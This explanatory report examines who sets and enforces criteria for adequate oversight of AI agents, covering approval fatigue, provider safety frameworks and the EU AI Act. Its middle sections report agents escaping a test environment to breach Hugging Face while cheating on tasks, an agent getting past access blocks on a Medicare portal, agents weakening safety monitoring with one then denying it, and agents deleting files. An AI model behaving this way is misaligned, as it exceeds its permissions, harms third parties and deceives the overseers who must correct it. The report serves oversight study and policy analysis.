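# Who decides what counts as adequate oversight of AI agents, and how those decisions are challenged

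## What is adequate oversight of an AI agent, and what has to be decided?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, and a language model decides which actions to take, how many and in what order as the work proceeds. Singapore's government acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" in a framework quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), and instead describes agents by their common features of planning and acting over several steps.

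Anyone who deploys an AI agent has to supervise it somehow. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to "sufficiently" mitigate risks (*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany). Most of the disagreement is about what "sufficiently" means. An oversight criterion is an attempt to specify this. It states a test that supervision of an agent must pass to count as adequate, for example that a person signs off every payment above a given sum.

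Disputes over such tests often involve three parties. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the agent and is responsible for that use, and may be a hospital, a software firm or an individual. An affected person is someone who neither built nor runs the agent but is affected by its actions, such as a supplier whose order an agent cancels.

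### Why an agent is harder to supervise than a single answer

A bank clerk who checks a credit score has one number to review and usually has time to review it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone overseeing an agent has to follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can review them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reports tasks that take from a handful of steps to thousands. Later steps also use the results of earlier ones, so a wrong figure that an agent retrieves early on can end up in an email to a customer.

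Even a small task leaves a lot to read. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe how researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and left a log of 7,230 words.

An agent can also do damage very quickly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some losses are permanent, or close to it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Both are press accounts of single incidents, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show why a check an hour later may be worthless. An agent with a mailbox, a database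 and a payment account can also spread one mistake across all three, and a person who watches only the database will miss most of it.

Testing an AI agent before release has limits, so some of the checking has to happen while it runs. Agents are useful because they can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance.

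### Prior approval, live monitoring and review afterwards

Under prior approval, which practitioners often call human in the loop, a person must agree before the agent acts. This can stop a bad action before it has any effect, so it is the natural choice for payments and deletions. But it depends on the person reading the requests, and people who see dozens a day tend to stop reading them, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

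Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of the effect. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. A software classifier that checks each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

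Anthropic published these figures to support making that classifier the default. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than a developer working on a live database. In a programmer's blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% that the classifier let through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with its experiment. Users reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself, and people may reject a plan for reasons of taste. Still, the gap suggests that people scrutinise a single plan better than many small requests.

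Live monitoring, or human on the loop, means that people or software watch the agent as it works and can interrupt it. Anthropic's classifier is an example of monitoring by software. The system falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Monitoring can catch an agent that repeats the same steps, departs from its plan or issues a known dangerous type of command. It cannot prevent damage that is done before anyone reacts, and it is poor at catching mistakes that look like ordinary work.

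Human monitoring may also be rarer than policy documents assume. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it ran. They gave it small tasks that finished quickly, which the researchers suspect is why they saw little need to watch. One developer who tried to correct an agent mid-task could not get it back on track, and began stopping and restarting it instead. These interviews date from the summer of 2025, and Anthropic now promotes leaving agents to run for hours, so the developers' habit of assigning short tasks may not last. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt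 more often when something looks odd.

Short runs are a common compromise. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention, according to a summary in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

The developers talked most about review after the fact. It suits work that someone can still correct, and it can expose patterns that no single action would reveal, but it cannot restore a deleted file or undo the leak of a secret. Reviewers also miss much of what they could in principle find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent and planted defects that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, although the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated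 their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Time and programming skill made a difference, but experience with AI agents did not. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Seeing a visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

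### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

In a study that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed oversight at a computational biology laboratory. Staff there have unusually good reasons to check, because they are testing how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, carry out ordinary research tasks. They run the agents under fixed conditions and then examine outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching continuously.

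In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across flies. The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first counted it a success. On closer review, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so checking only the answer would not have revealed the error.

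Passi and Singh describe three oversight practices. Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the run. Real-time monitoring takes place during the run, sometimes with required stops for approval, and post-hoc auditing means reconstructing the work afterwards. These practices don't correspond one to one with prior approval, live monitoring and review, since a user may decide while steering which actions will need approval, then give that approval during the run. Steering also includes measures that need no human attention when the agent acts, such as blocking access to a folder or capping the number of tool calls. A deployer that relies on such limits has fewer actions to supervise.

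Effective oversight, on their account, has four components:

- **Knowledge** of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its intermediate steps as well as its output.
- **Control** over its permissions and direction.
- **Intervention** in time to pause, redirect or reverse it.

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the products studied, builders tended to provide intervention and sometimes control but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Users then risk being blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

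A laboratory set up to test agents will probably check them more carefully than a busy accounts department would, so the difficulties it met are likely to be worse elsewhere. The four components describe what an overseer needs, but not how much of each is enough.

### Mistaken assumptions about the human overseer

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues against twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken. The first two concern the technology, the next seven how people and systems interact, and the last three human behaviour.

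| Mistaken assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation leaves human judgement alone | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
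| A decision with a human supervisor is not automated | Police in Durham frequently followed a reoffending score |
| The overseer has authority to decide | An advisory group had no power over the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm |
| Humans and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control |
| The overseer has working means to override | Polish job advisers had excessive workloads, and some managers discouraged overrides |
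| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge IBM Watson's cancer advice |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training to interpret a violence-risk score |
| Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian |
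| Overseers have intentions that fit the role | Australian officials processed automated welfare debts under volume targets |

The EDPS chose these cases because oversight failed in them, so they cannot show how often it fails, and they concern automated decisions in general rather than AI agents specifically. The EDPS also reports stronger evidence from an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Better screens and more training might not fix this, because the problem is what overseers think their employer wants.

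Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who delegate work gradually lose the skill they need to spot errors in it, because they get less practice. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older forms of automation and from chatbots, so the size of the effect for agents is still uncertain. If they are right, a deployer's oversight can get worse over the years even if its written procedure stays the same.

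### Four decisions inside one question

Calling oversight "adequate" involves four decisions, and different people can make each of them.

The criterion for adequate oversight may come from a legislature, a standards body, a provider that chooses a default setting or a deployer that adopts an internal rule. Even where the law requires human oversight, as EU law does for high-risk systems, the provider may decide much of the detail.

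Someone judges whether a particular arrangement meets the criterion. This may be the team that runs the agent or an auditor, who checks an organisation's oversight against stated criteria but does not run that oversight. Both need evidence, mainly the agent log, which records what the agent did and on whose instructions.

Someone can enforce the result. A regulator may be able to impose a fine, and a customer may be able to end a contract. Another way to enforce it is to revoke the credentials, account or model access that the agent needs to act.

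And someone hears a complaint, from a user or from an affected person who may not know that an agent was involved.

Problems arise when people assume that anyone who has one of these powers also has the others. The advisory group on the UK exam algorithm could form a judgement but could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Polish job advisers had formal authority to override a classification, but some of their managers forbade them to use it. Passi and Singh therefore advise deployers to name in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records or contest an output before anyone relies on it.

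### A purchasing agent, worked through

If a company's purchasing agent takes 1,200 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one, approving every action in advance would take 40 hours a day, or five people working eight-hour days. If the company instead sends a reviewer only the orders above a certain price, and sets that price so that 5% of actions qualify, the reviewer would see 60 actions a day and need two hours.

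Suppose that 1% of actions are wrong, which makes 12 errors a day, and that the errors fall evenly across cheap and expensive orders. The reviewer will see 5% of them, or 0.6 a day, and the other 11.4 will go through. Reviewing a share *s* of the actions takes 40*s* hours and covers 12*s* errors, so finding each further error takes three hours and twenty minutes. This assumes that the reviewer never misses an error. A reviewer who checked 5% of actions and did only as well as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, at 28 in 71, would catch about one error every four days.

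The price threshold is more sensible than it looks from the number of errors alone. If the most expensive 5% of orders made up 60% of spending, the reviewer would see about 60% of the money in wrong orders. But price is a poor guide to some kinds of harm. A cheap valve of the wrong type can stop a hospital machine, and an agent can place forty small duplicate orders without any of them crossing the threshold.

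Engineers can improve on this, for example by adding a rule for new suppliers, building a better detector of odd orders, or making the agent itself more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At this company, that difference would save almost four hours a day. However, the reliability target was 76%, and no measurement of the two systems could have shown whether that was good enough.

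The company could try to decide how much to review by comparing costs. If a reviewer costs £25 an hour, moving from 5% review to full review adds 38 hours, or £950 a day, and at best stops 11.4 more errors. Full review pays for itself only if the average error costs more than about £83. If the average error costs £20, the company loses less money by letting those errors through, about 2,850 in a year of 250 working days. This calculation includes only the company's own losses. It leaves out the harm to a supplier whose order the agent wrongly cancels, or to a patient who waits for the valve, unless whoever sets the threshold decides to include it.

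## How do AI companies set oversight criteria for their own agents?

Before a company sets a price threshold for its purchasing agent, the provider has already decided what the agent may do without asking, and often how closely to watch it.

AI companies set oversight criteria in several places. The most formal is the safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and the safeguards those abilities require. Managers apply the framework when they decide whether to release a model. Product teams choose the default permissions and approval settings. Security and research staff decide how to monitor the agents the company runs internally, and a usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product.

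Safety frameworks deal with the worst outcomes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. A wrongly cancelled order or a deleted television season therefore normally falls outside the framework. For these smaller harms, the provider's main decision about oversight is its choice of default setting in the product.

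The documents also differ in legal force. A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise risks mainly its reputation. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and handles legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It overlaps with OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the company's own rules for dangerous abilities.

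### What must be true, and who signs off

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the parts that companies' published frameworks tend to share. These include conditions for halting development, arrangements for accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. The details differ a good deal between companies.

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities by two thresholds, High and Critical. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) says a board committee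 can delay a release over safety concerns.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed when Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that its models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already create.

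| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before a release | A published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risks of a model at High or above |
| For use inside the company | A published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Since August 2026, monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for models above a set level of ability |
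| Who signs off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who else can intervene | Board and Trust, when marginal risk is important to the case | Board committee, which can delay a release |

An outsider with the right access could check whether OpenAI's monitoring was on during a particular run. Anthropic's rules mostly cover procedure, so the outsider could check whether a report came out on time and whether the right people approved it, but not whether a given agent had enough supervision. But OpenAI announced its monitoring rule in a blog post, while Anthropic's policy can change only with board approval, and the company records each change in a public log.

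Neither company has a numerical test for adequate oversight. OpenAI's framework relies on the word "sufficiently" as much as the Dagstuhl definition did. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical newsletter ailabwatch welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

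Anthropic used to list specific controls for future models but now considers such lists too rigid. It prefers that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety, though it acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. For AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could sabotage them, it recommends that every leading developer argue that the systems will not cause catastrophic, irreversible damage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will. Its narrower, firm plan is to report every three to six months on its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the overall level of risk.

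Whether a model has crossed a threshold can be a matter of judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Anthropic has since redefined the threshold twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic's own employees apply this test, although the company wants to use the model.

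### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's criteria for its own agents failed in July 2026, when agents in internal cybersecurity tests got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible, and the agents were largely trying to cheat by finding answers to their test tasks. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach were among those 198.

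According to OpenAI's technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

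On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the message board. On 19 July, 22 days after the June alert, another alert led staff to begin stopping the runs. By then, Hugging Face had itself disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its runs on 20 July and announced its part in the breach the next day.

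The on-call staff could apparently have stopped the evaluation in June, but they judged the activity tolerable. What the May team had seen did not reach the people who needed it in July. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It published a blog post and a technical report on 26 August, and accepted slightly more blame in the blog post. It wrote there that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, whereas the technical report, as Axios quotes it, has "could have".

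OpenAI had capable monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. It had focused monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly agents in everyday internal use and large training runs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any criterion that applies only to models or tasks the company already believes to be risky has a serious weakness, because if the company underestimates the risk, the monitoring will be missing where it is needed.

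The formal framework had a similar gap, because OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical threshold. For models rated High, the requirement covers deployment, so it gives little protection against a model that nobody intends to deploy. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.6 Sol model High, and it describes the research model behind the breach as comparable to Sol in scale.

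OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company also used findings from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and monitors tend to look good when judged on an incident their developers have just studied.

### OpenAI's new rule for agents in training

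*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a much more definite criterion. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, the rule covers every use with tools.

OpenAI's detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

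Together, these limits allow an agent to continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed days, but far too slow for the alleged deletion of 48,000 files in 103 seconds. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would remove the wait for a person.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, though the amount varies widely between tasks. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which overstates it because the estimate excludes computing that OpenAI does not monitor. The added computing still gives the company a reason to define the monitored group narrowly, and the people who define that group are also responsible for finishing models.

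OpenAI has sometimes interrupted its own work to apply stricter controls or do more testing. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In a separate case, OpenAI staff quoted by the newsletter thezvi said the company took down a popular internal system for further testing, although this set back its own research somewhat.

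OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind on a leading model. OpenAI's ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify it. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which OpenAI published in October, describes tests of the monitoring system, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. These tests address the main doubt about August's rule, which is whether monitors can catch behaviour that their developers have not seen before, but OpenAI designs the tests as well as running the monitors.

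In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

### The Medicare portal and the late warning

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, records that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks, opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials were not aware of it reaching any personal Medicare information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026)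 reports that OpenAI's review also found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the agent activity may have compromised three other government systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government's emails and text messages show delays in Canberra as well.

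OpenAI may not have noticed the access for some of the 84 days, and for some of them it may have known but not yet told anyone. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay. The second depends on a decision by managers, and neither High and Critical thresholds nor a 30-minute pause rule specifies when to warn an outsider. Services Australia, though a government agency, was the affected person in this case, and for nearly three months it did not know to check its server for other damage from this agent.

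Disclosure was faster in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI notified the company and announced its own involvement within about a day of linking itself to the intrusion. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it publicly, so OpenAI had less choice about whether to disclose its role.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it. These cases suggest that an oversight criterion should require not only that monitoring is in place, but also that agents cannot weaken it and that someone will notice if it stops working.

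The published cases show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are, because OpenAI chooses what to publish. A company that monitors more closely will also find more failures, so a rival with a shorter list may just have weaker monitoring.

### What deployers and users still have to decide

OpenAI's monitoring also covers some of its customers' agents. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and it can stop a conversation. The agent does not wait for this asynchronous review before acting, so a deletion could be complete before the monitor reacts. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for "consequential actions".

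This leaves the deployer to decide which actions are consequential. That is partly sensible, since OpenAI cannot know that a particular cheap valve keeps a hospital machine running. But a provider can then offer an agent for general use and leave one of the hardest decisions about supervising it to a deployer who knows much less about how it fails.

Anthropic made a classifier the default in Claude Code after its paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. A deployer can use both a classifier and human approval by reserving human approval for a few important decisions, such as whether to accept an agent's plan.

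Deployers also need to know which safeguards come with the product. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. This is one company's measurement on one kind of task, but it suggests that a deployer that connects the same model to its own software could get a much riskier agent than the one ordinary users see. If the company said only that "the model" passed its safety tests, the deployer would not know whether those tests included the production software and instructions.

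Usage policies, by contrast, govern what people do with an agent. They can forbid customers from using one for an attack, but they do little about an agent that departs from a harmless instruction, as the one researching medicine spending did. Anthropic thinks companies will eventually need usage policies for their own staff. It recommends that companies adopt one once AI can automate most AI research, with controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting around it.

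### When a company changes its own rules

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must meet the policy's criteria, also propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Some revisions loosen a rule that the company found hard to keep. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the short deadline had pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. That explanation is reasonable, but a company can nearly always find one like it. Other revisions add checks. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must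 approve the reviewer. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees.

The most disputed revision, version 3.0, came on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, fix shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent.

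Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers, so if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence on policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

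Anthropic kept two conditional commitments to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its research-automation threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then delay until its own measures matched theirs.

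Suppose three companies are close to such a model and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither commitment applies. People would probably most want to know what Anthropic will do in this situation, but Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which would be true even if it had no policy.

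In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including some from people who otherwise disagree about AI, from safety researchers to advocates of faster development. The number of signatures does not establish whether a unilateral pause would make the world safer.

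That depends mostly on what competitors would do. If they would use the pause to overtake Anthropic, and their safeguards are worse, Anthropic's argument is strong. If a pause by one leading company would make it easier for others to pause, or for governments to require it, then dropping the promise gave up something valuable. The length of the pause also matters. OpenAI's slowdown in August shows that a leading developer can stop some of its training for two weeks without first securing the same promise from its rivals. But that slowdown followed a serious breach, and stopping for two weeks sacrifices much less than stopping until adequate safeguards are developed.

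Under its old promise to pause, Anthropic also decided what counted as adequate safeguards, so it could have avoided a pause by lowering that standard without breaking the promise. Removing the promise was at least a visible change that critics could respond to. They could not make Anthropic restore the promise, because the company's board still had the power to amend the policy.

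## What does European Union law require, and who fills in the detail?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, regardless of a company's own safety policy. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the oversight duty does not apply until December 2027, and the Act does not specify how many of an agent's actions a person must check or how fast they must react.

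The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked standards bodies to supply that detail by turning the Act's general duties into technical tests. If the Commission accepts the result, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. In most cases the provider judges whether its own system passes, though public authorities can check afterwards.

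A recruitment agent might read job applications, rank the candidates and email the rejections. EU legislators decided that such an agent needs human oversight. A committee of outside experts is writing the tests, the company that sells the agent will declare that the agent meets them, and the employer will choose who watches it. An authority may not check the arrangement until something has gone wrong.

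### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. A provider can build the measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things:

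- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

These abilities are close to the knowledge, observation, control and intervention that Passi and Singh found overseers need. But providers must supply them only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves as much room for judgement as "sufficiently" does in OpenAI's framework. Article 14 does not settle whether a weekly review of rejected candidates is proportionate, as the seller of the recruitment agent could argue, or whether a person should approve every rejection, as a rejected candidate might think.

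Legislators did set a fixed test for one use, the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 is also hard to apply to some agents. Unlike a credit score, which a bank clerk can disregard, an agent's email can't be reversed once a candidate has read it. Stopping an agent halfway through a series of payments could leave the accounts in a worse state than letting it finish, so someone has to define a safe state for each task.

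Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the employer that uses the recruitment agent. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent and tell its workers before introducing a high-risk system at work. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement would help people like the Polish job advisers whose managers forbade them to override a classification.

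The law sets no minimum number of staff, so one trained person with full authority could still face more applications than anyone can read. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the employer makes the first decision. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must write guidelines, so employers should eventually get more help applying it.

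### When an agent counts as high-risk

An agent can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. Or it may serve a purpose the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing or access to public benefits. A system with a listed purpose is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the recruitment agent would probably not qualify.

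Classification depends on the purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. This test is hard to apply to general-purpose agents, which are sold for almost any task. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent marketed for a broad range of tasks counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a manager using the agent to sort CVs.

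The draft guidelines also deal with attempts to split a task among several agents. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, the Commission would treat the agents as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Arthur Cox, another Irish firm, explains that adding a human reviewer does not change a high-risk system's classification, because the Act already requires human oversight of such systems.

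| Agent | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Performs a safety function in a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk |
| Office agent advertised for any task | High-risk under the draft guidelines, unless the provider consistently excludes such uses |
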